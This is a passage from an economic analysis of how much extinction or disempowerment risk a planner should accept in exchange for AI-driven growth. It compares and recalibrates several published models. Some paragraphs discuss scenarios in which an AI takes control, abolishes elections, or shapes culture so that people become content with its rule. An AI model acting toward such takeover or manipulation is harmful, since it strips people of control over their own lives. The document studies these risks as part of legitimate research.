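| Nine-tenths of what it would have been (φ = 0.9) | 85% | 34% | 16% |
| Today's consumption forever, with no growth | 80% | 40% | 27% |

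The second row repeats the cut-offs for extinction, since the two outcomes are then equally bad.

When both dangers are present, the planner can express the risk of disempowerment as an equivalent risk of extinction. With γ = 2, a one-percentage-point chance of disempowerment is as bad as 0.52 points of extinction risk if φ is 0.5, and as bad as 1.95 points if φ is −1. This affects how to read surveys that combine the two dangers, such as the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the median was 5%. If half of that is extinction and half is disempowerment, it is equivalent to a 3.8% risk of extinction when φ is 0.5, so the planner adopts the AI, and to 7.4% when φ is −1, so the planner refuses.

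### What the 40% figure leaves out

In the bottom row of the table, consumption stays at today's level forever. Everyone gets 6 units of welfare a year, which adds up to 300, only 8% less than the 325 that people could expect without the AI. A planner with γ = 2, who refuses a 5% risk of extinction, therefore accepts a 40% chance that nobody ever gets richer again. The contrast is even sharper under Growiec and Prettner's main assumptions, where the planner refuses a 0.3% risk of immediate extinction but would accept a 73% chance of permanent stagnation.

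The 40% figure would be defensible if stagnation were all that happened, because most people who live on the average American income have good lives, and most of the world has much less. But utility in these models depends only on consumption. Suppose consumption stopped rising because an AI had taken charge of everything, abolished elections and begun to decide where people may live and whether they may have children. The figure would still be 40%, as long as the AI supplied everyone with $40,000 worth of goods a year.

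The problem is worse if people's consumption keeps growing under AI control. If it grew at 2% a year, φ would be 1 and the planner would accept any chance of this outcome short of certainty. If it grew at 10%, the planner would count relative disempowerment, in which people are rich but powerless, as a success.

The best outcome in Growiec and Prettner's scheme, "cornucopia", has this problem too, because the AI shares people's goals but has still taken control from them. With γ = 1.5, cornucopia is only 0.28% better than a future without a takeover. If living under such an AI made life even 0.3% worse in ways that consumption does not capture, the planner would refuse it even with no risk of misalignment.

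### Putting a value on control

So φ has to come from a moral judgement about what control is worth, and people can make that judgement in several ways.

Growiec and Prettner in effect set φ at zero, in line with Ord's definition of existential risk, so the 4.9% limit for γ = 2 applies to the sum of the two risks. But Ord's definition is about the potential of the species, while the planner adds up the welfare of individuals. For an individual, a φ of zero means that life without control is no better than death, and many people living under dictatorships today would disagree.

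Another way to set φ is to ask how much consumption people would give up to keep control. With γ = 2, welfare without AI is 325, which is 25 below the utility ceiling of 350. Giving up half of consumption forever doubles this shortfall to 50 and lowers welfare to 300. Someone who would give up at most half therefore has a φ of 0.92 and would accept a 40% chance of disempowerment. Someone who would give up at most nine-tenths has a φ of 0.31 and would accept a 6.9% chance.

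Health economists often value an illness by asking what risk of death a patient would accept for a cure, and the same question can be used to estimate φ. A person who would accept up to a 30% risk of death to escape disempowerment has a φ of 0.7, which puts the limit at 15%. Someone who would rather die than live without freedom has a φ of zero or less. People who join revolutions take such risks, but they are not typical, and others may stay home because they expect to fail rather than because they are content.

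A model can also include control in the utility function. Jones infers from what Americans pay for safety that a year of life is worth 6 units, and those Americans were living in a free country. Some of the 6 units may come from that freedom, but we can't tell how many from the payments, because nearly everyone who made them was about equally free. Suppose it is 2 units. Losing 2 units a year forever amounts to a loss of 100 units at a 2% discount rate, even if the AI still delivers 10% growth, so the largest acceptable chance of losing control is 16.7/100, or 17%. If the AI were certain to take control while making everyone rich, the planner would adopt it only if control were worth less than a third of a unit a year, about 6% of the value of a year of life today.

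This last approach can also account for timing, since gradual disempowerment would begin some time after adoption. The table still uses the 2 units and the 2% discount rate.

| When people lack control | Welfare lost | Largest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| From adoption onwards, forever | 100 | 17% |
| For the first 100 years only | 86 | 19% |
| For the first 50 years only | 63 | 26% |
| From year 50 onwards, forever | 37 | 45% |

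At this discount rate, a permanent loss of control is hardly worse than one that lasts a century, even though permanence is what makes lock-in so alarming. If the rate were 0.2%, the first century would account for only 18% of the total loss.

All of these methods rely on the preferences of people alive now, and those preferences might change. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want, and that AI may come to produce much of that culture. People born under AI rule might be happy with it and report a φ close to 1. It is unclear whether that should reassure anyone today, since an AI could make people content with its rule by influencing what they believe and want.

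### Fates worse than death

Growiec and Prettner list physical and mental suffering in "a dystopian world under TAI rule" (TAI is transformative AI) among the possible side effects of growth, but their calculations exclude it. They assume that consumption never falls below subsistence, so that utility is never negative. Death has a utility of zero in their model, so it would count as an improvement over a life with negative utility.

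Jones's utility function goes below zero only at low incomes, where it fits poorly. With γ = 2, living on about $3,000 a year forever gives a φ of −1. A negative φ would more plausibly come from severe and lasting suffering, which has little to do with the level of consumption.

φ has no lower limit. At φ = −10, a planner with γ = 2 accepts at most a 0.5% chance of such a future, and this maximum shrinks further as φ falls. The answer then depends almost entirely on how bad the worst outcomes could be and how likely they are, and nobody has data on either.

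A negative φ also changes which safety measures are worth having. Suppose an AI carries a 4% risk of extinction, which the planner with γ = 2 accepts. A new safety measure would prevent half of these extinctions but leave the survivors permanently disempowered. If φ is 0.5, the remaining danger is equivalent to a 3% risk of extinction, so the measure helps. If φ is −1, the danger is equivalent to a 5.9% risk, and the planner rejects an AI that it would have accepted without the measure.

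### When the gains reach only some people

A planner who adds up individual welfare treats a 40% chance that everyone stagnates the same as a certainty that 40% of people do. The limits in the three-outcome table therefore also give the largest share of the population that the planner would leave disempowered so that the rest could have 10% growth. With γ = 2, the planner would refuse an AI that made some people rich but left more than 40% of the population with wages that never rose again, even if there were no risk of extinction.

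In a milder case, nobody ends up poorer than they would have been without the AI, but most people gain little. The acceptable extinction risk then depends on how the gains are spread. In the middle columns of the next table, everyone receives the same percentage of the extra consumption that 10% growth would have brought them, and the rest benefits nobody. In the last two columns, the same percentage of the population gets 10% growth and everyone else gets the usual 2%.

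| Share | Cut-off if everyone gets this share of the gain, γ = 1 | The same, γ = 2 | Cut-off if this share of people gets the full gain, γ = 1 | The same, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 4.9% | 36% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 33% | 4.2% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 26% | 2.6% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 17% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.05% |

With γ = 2, spreading a tenth of the gain over everyone justifies about five times as much risk as giving the full gain to a tenth of the people. The gain is so large that a small share of it is still substantial. After 50 years of 10% growth, 1% of the extra consumption would raise everyone from 2.7 times today's level to 4.2 times. Concentrated gains are worth much less because the people who receive them soon approach the utility ceiling. Even infinite wealth for a tenth of the population would raise the cut-off only from 0.5% to 0.8%.

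Other views of fairness set stricter limits on acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner describe a general welfare formula in which one parameter sets the aversion to inequality. At one extreme, following the philosopher John Rawls, the planner cares only about the worst-off person. Such a planner would accept no extinction risk if that person gained nothing from the AI. Growiec and Prettner leave inequality out of their own calculations and acknowledge that this understates the possible harm. They add that even an AI whose goals match human welfare in principle would have to follow a particular version of the formula, and that version could be bad for many people. For instance, an AI that maximised average welfare might keep the population small.

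The figures for shared gains assume that each person's share stays fixed. If people receive their share mainly through wages, it will shrink as machines take over the work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies that could replace wages at each stage, from AI as a tool to the automation of every essential task. The table suggests that such policies could make a large difference even if they captured little of the gain, as long as they reached everyone.

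Whether governments would adopt them depends on who holds power. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, compare ways of deciding how much to automate when wealth is more concentrated than labour. Society automates less than would maximise output if each person has one vote, but may automate too much if votes are allocated by dollar. In both cases, the gap widens as wealth becomes more concentrated. They also find that, under plausible conditions, a competitive market automates more than is best for social welfare.

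*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models an economy with workers, owners of capital and a state that acts for the owners. Automation raises the owners' share of income and makes a workers' revolt more likely to succeed. If a revolt succeeds, the owners lose their capital forever. To prevent this, the state can limit automation, tax the owners to pay for public services, or repress the workers.

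As automation advances, repression tends to become a better option for the owners than redistribution, because its cost is a fixed share of output while the cost of keeping workers content keeps rising. In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, repression uses up 65% of output and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt in each period. Once machines do nearly everything, the owners can expect to keep 0.35 × 0.95, or 33%, of output. Under redistribution, they would pay half of output in tax and still face a 38% chance of revolt, so they could expect to keep only 0.5 × 0.62, or 31%. The state in this illustration starts with redistribution and switches to repression once the owners have accumulated enough capital.

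Acemoglu and colleagues find that the economy ends in repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. New jobs for people don't change this result, and cheap AI surveillance would strengthen it. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners eventually support a coup.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the state serves only the owners, for which the paper's historical cases give mixed support. The Mexican state used force when miners feared that machines would replace them, while the American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. Where the assumption holds, lost control is the expected result of automation, so λ is close to 100% for the workers rather than a few per cent. Adopting the AI would then be good for them only if φ were above 1, meaning that they would be better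 off repressed with the AI than free without it.

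## Why the models give different answers

Nearly all of these models are versions of one problem. Lashkari writes it as choosing an action a to maximise

π(a)·W_C(a) + (1 − π(a))·W_N(a)

where π is the probability of a catastrophe, W_C is welfare after a catastrophe and W_N is welfare without one. Where W_C is zero, as in Jones's first two models, the best action is the one at which

(1 − π) × (rise in W_N from doing slightly more) = W_N × (rise in π from doing slightly more)

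The main models differ in what the planner chooses (a), what the AI offers and what can go wrong. If a is the number of years to run the AI, the result is Jones's stopping rule. If a is a yes-or-no decision, comparing the total for each answer gives the cut-off risk. In Jones's later work on safety spending, a is an amount of money, and spending more lowers both the probability of catastrophe and consumption.

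| Model | The planner's choice | Benefit | Danger | Can the planner stop, wait or learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, first model | Years of use | 10% growth while the AI runs | Extinction, with the same risk every year | Can stop |
| Jones, second model | Adopt or refuse | Permanently faster growth, perhaps longer lives | Extinction at adoption | No |
| Jones, safety spending | Share of GDP to spend | Lower risk from an AI that arrives anyway | Extinction | No |
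| Growiec and Prettner | Accept or refuse an AI takeover | 30% growth | Extinction at once, later, or with a risk that builds up | No |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | When each sector adopts | Faster-growing output | Lasting damage to output | Can wait and learn; some sectors can stop |
| Gans | Share of the economy that uses AI | Extra output | Damage where people use the AI | Learns by use; can stop in one version |
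| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Consumption to give up for safety | Better technology | Catastrophe, with a risk that depends on technology and its pace | Can hold back existing technology |

Faster growth makes Jones's planner accept more risk, but it makes Acemoglu and Lensman's planner adopt the technology more slowly when damages are large. This disagreement follows from the differences in the "Danger" column. In Jones's model, if the gamble fails, people lose the future they would have had without the AI, and that loss is the same however productive the AI would have been. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology also does more damage.

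The planners in the table's models weigh outcomes by a single set of probabilities. Lashkari raises the possibility that a planner who distrusts all the estimates might instead prepare for the worst one in a plausible range. If estimates of extinction risk range from 1% to 7%, Jones's planner with γ = 2 adopts the AI when it acts on the midpoint of 4%, but refuses when it acts on the worst case of 7%. The logarithmic planner adopts the AI in both cases.

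### A 4,000-fold disagreement

The largest disagreement is between two models that look almost the same. When both use a curvature of γ = 2 and set the utility of death to zero, Jones's planner accepts a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9%, while Growiec and Prettner's accepts about 0.001%.

The two models' other published assumptions make the gap harder to explain, because three differences between them should make Growiec and Prettner's planner more willing to take risks than Jones's. Jones's cut-off is 4.9%. Raising growth with the AI from 10% to 30% increases it to 6.3%. Also raising the discount rate from 2% to 3% increases it to 7.4%, and also lowering background growth from 2% to 1.75% increases it to 7.8%.

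The whole difference comes from the value of a year of life. Jones sets it at six years of consumption by choosing the constant ū. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence instead, which leaves no constant to adjust. The value of a year of life then depends only on the curvature and on today's consumption, C0, as a multiple of subsistence:

v = (C0^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1), or log C0 when γ = 1

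Growiec and Prettner's results imply a C0 of about 47,000, though the replication files they posted in May 2026 should give the exact figure. At that value, a year of life is worth 10.8 years of consumption if γ = 1, about 430 if γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 if γ = 2.

At average consumption of $40,000, the last two figures are $17 million and $1.9 billion for each year of life, compared with Jones's figure of about $250,000. A person with γ = 2 and C0 = 47,000 would give up 82% of their consumption for the rest of their life to remove a one-off 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, something nobody does in practice. With v = 6, they would give up 0.06%, or $24 a year.

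The problem seems to be the units. The number 47,000 looks like a year's consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. If subsistence were $1,000 a year, C0 would be about 40. With γ = 1.5, a year of life would then be worth about 11 years of consumption, and the largest acceptable immediate risk would be 10%. With γ = 2, the figures would be about 39 years and 1.4%.

### Growiec and Prettner's results with v = 6

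Their model is easy to recalculate with Jones's value of a year of life. For γ = 1.5, v = 6 requires ū = 8. With their 3% discount rate, 1.75% background growth and 30% growth with the AI, welfare is

without the takeover: 8/0.03 − 2/(0.03 + 0.5 × 0.0175) = 215.1

with aligned and correctable AI: 8/0.03 − 2/(0.03 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 255.6

The cut-off is 1 − 215.1/255.6, or 16%, instead of 0.28%. The next table compares their published limits with the recalculated ones.

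| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest immediate risk, published | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| With v = 6 | 59% | 16% | 8% |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, published | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| With v = 6 | 34 years | 63 years | 85 years |
| Largest risk of extinction in year 50, published | any | 1.2% | none |
| With v = 6 | any | 68% | 35% |

The logarithmic results change least because the published version already had a fairly ordinary value of life, 10.8 years of consumption. The others change far more. In the published results, lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 raises the acceptable immediate risk about 240-fold, but with v fixed at 6, the same change only doubles the risk. Most of the apparent effect of curvature therefore came from the value of life, which changed whenever γ did.

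The limit on continuing risk rises too. With γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts an annual risk that climbs to at most 0.009%. With v = 6, the planner would accept a constant annual risk of about 0.5%.

These changes reverse some of the planner's decisions. To represent AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimate, Growiec and Prettner use a 1% chance that the AI is misaligned from the start and a 1% chance that nobody can correct it later. With γ = 1.5, the planner refuses even this AI under their published calibration. With v = 6, the planner accepts it, and also accepts 10% for each probability if the later extinction would come in year 50. Raising γ to 2 makes the planner refuse the 10% version but still accept the 1% one. These results undermine the paper's conclusion that a planner with γ above 1 would avoid transformative AI unless it were almost completely safe.

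Growiec and Prettner's case for spending on safety weakens much less. With logarithmic utility, the most the planner would give up to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction falls only from 87.5% of consumption to 80%. For γ of 1.5 and 2, it falls from nearly all consumption to 91% and 88%, respectively. Growth of 30% from AI would soon make up for even a huge sacrifice of consumption, so at any of these values of life the planner would give up a great deal to make the AI safe.

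Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% limit comes from their choice of units. Someone could defend the limit by arguing that extinction is much worse than the deaths of the people it kills, but Growiec and Prettner don't make that argument. With γ = 1.5 and v = 6, extinction would have to be about 67 times as bad as losing the welfare of a future without AI.

### Changing one input at a time

When the models use the same value of life, the other inputs matter much less than curvature. The table below starts from Jones's one-off gamble, in which a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the discount rate is 2%, and the AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. Each row changes only one input.

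| Input changed | Cut-off, γ = 1 | Cut-off, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 4.9% |
| Year of life worth 3 years of consumption | 50% | 8.7% |
| Year of life worth 12 | 24% | 2.6% |
| Discount rate 5% | 20% | 5.7% |
| Discount rate 1% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Discount rate 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% |
| Growth with the AI 5% | 18% | 3.2% |
| Growth with the AI 30% | 67% | 6.3% |
| Background growth 1% | 41% | 7.3% |
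| Background growth 3% | 32% | 3.4% |

None of these changes raises the cut-off above 9% for γ = 2 or lowers it below 17% for logarithmic utility. Someone who is sure about the curvature of utility therefore knows roughly how much risk to accept in this gamble, even if they are unsure about everything else. The main exception is when γ = 2 and the discount rate is very low.

With γ = 2, doubling the value of a year of life roughly halves the cut-off. These models measure welfare in units worth a year of today's consumption. The gain from 10% growth is 16.7 units whatever a year of life is worth, so a higher value of life increases only the loss from extinction. Growiec and Prettner's calibration sets the value of a year of life, v, at nearly 8,000 times Jones's figure, which alone lowers the cut-off from several per cent to a thousandth of one per cent.

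### Why patience works in opposite directions

A lower discount rate makes the γ = 2 planner less willing to risk extinction for growth and the logarithmic planner more willing. Both give more weight to the distant future, but the logarithmic planner places a higher value on the growth AI would bring to it.

With γ = 2, ordinary growth eventually brings people close to the utility ceiling anyway. Even with no discounting, the total gain from faster growth is therefore only 1/0.02 − 1/0.10 = 40 units, however long humanity lasts. The value of the future that extinction would destroy grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero. A life at the ceiling is worth 350 units at a 2% discount rate and 7,000 at 0.1%. The cut-off therefore approaches zero as the discount rate does, just as it does for an immediate singularity.

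With logarithmic utility, people without the AI never catch up. After t years, growth has added 0.02t to their yearly utility and 0.10t to that of people with the AI. As the planner looks further ahead, these gains increasingly outweigh the 6 units that everyone starts with, and the future with AI approaches being five times as good as the future without it. The cut-off therefore approaches 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%.

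Growiec and Prettner's tables show the same split. With logarithmic utility and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the largest acceptable immediate risk from 34% to 88%. With γ = 1.5, the same change lowers it.

Any ceiling on utility, however high, reverses the logarithmic result if the discount rate is low enough. With γ = 1.01, the cut-off for 10% growth rises to about 62% as the discount rate falls to 0.2%, then declines towards zero as the rate falls further. The two utility functions are almost identical at any income people have experienced, but they imply opposite choices for a planner who hardly discounts the future.

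The choice of curvature also matters more when the discount rate is lower. The cut-off under logarithmic utility is about seven times the cut-off for γ = 2 at a 2% discount rate, and about 140 times at 0.1%.

### Evidence from risk and saving

Economists usually estimate curvature from how people handle risky incomes and how they spread spending over time. Suppose a coin toss would either double or reduce someone's consumption for life. With γ = 2, they would accept the toss only if the possible reduction were less than 33%. With logarithmic utility the limit is 50%, and with γ = 0.5 it is 66%. A person who would refuse the toss when the possible reduction is 40% has a γ above 1.

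Saving behavior gives another measure of the curvature, γ. In the standard model of saving, when the interest rate rises by one percentage point, people postpone some spending and their consumption grows faster by 1/γ points a year. That is half a point if γ is 2 and two points if γ is 0.5, so a weak response to interest rates is a sign of high curvature.

Growiec and Prettner cite three studies, by Hall (1988), Chetty (2006) and Guvenen (2006), and report that most of the individual estimates in this literature are above 1. They therefore use γ = 1.5 in their main case, though they treat everything from 0.7 to 2 as reasonable.

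In Jones's gamble, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 36% for logarithmic utility, 10% for γ = 1.5 and 4.9% for γ = 2. If the estimates of γ from risk and saving are the right ones to use, the acceptable risk for an AI that brings permanent 10% growth is therefore probably between a few per cent and a few tens of per cent.

These estimates come from choices between different amounts of consumption, in which the person is alive either way.

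### Evidence from the value of life

Lashkari's evidence on how the value of life varies with income comes from choices in which people trade money against the risk of death. When consumption rises by 1%, the money value of a year of life, u/u′, rises for two reasons. The year becomes more enjoyable, which raises u by (1/v)%, and an extra dollar matters less, which lowers u′ by γ%.

Lashkari puts the total increase at 0.5% to 1%, so γ is roughly 0.3 to 0.8 when v is 6. A different value of life would not change the main conclusion, because subtracting any positive 1/v leaves γ below 1 as long as the total is at most 1%.

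The conflict with higher values of γ is clear at a lower income. Someone who consumes $8,000 a year consumes a fifth of the American average in Jones's calibration. If a year of life is worth $240,000 at average consumption and its value changes with income as Lashkari reports, a year of this person's life is worth between $48,000 and $107,000. Logarithmic utility gives $35,000, a γ of 1.5 gives about $12,600, and a γ of 2 gives $3,200, less than half of what the person consumes. Every curvature that Jones uses gives a value below this range, but γ = 2 is much further below it than logarithmic utility.

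In Jones's gamble, a γ in Lashkari's range makes the planner accept any extinction risk short of certainty. Few people would act on that conclusion, but rejecting it doesn't show that the evidence about today's incomes is wrong.

Lashkari's evidence is closer than the other kind to the planner's question because it, too, is about trading wealth against death. But neither kind covers the incomes that 10% growth would eventually bring.

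The cut-off depends heavily on the value of γ at those unobserved incomes. Suppose that γ is 0.5 until people consume ten times as much as today, and 2 after that. This fits Lashkari's evidence, but it caps utility at about 13.5, a little over twice its present level. The cut-off for 10% growth is then 31%, whereas a planner with γ = 0.5 throughout would accept any risk short of certainty. Now suppose instead that γ is 2 up to ten times today's consumption and utility is logarithmic beyond it. The cut-off is 8%, compared with 4.9% if γ stays at 2. For an immediate singularity, a planner with these preferences would accept any risk short of certainty, because utility no longer has a ceiling.

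The choice of curvature affects the answer much less when the gains are closer to present experience. If the AI doubles consumption once and growth then continues at 2%, Lashkari's range of γ gives cut-offs between 11% and 24%. Logarithmic utility gives 9%, and γ = 2 gives 3.7%. With the other inputs at Jones's values, a planner with any γ from 0.3 to 2 would accept a 3% risk of extinction for this gain and refuse a 25% risk.
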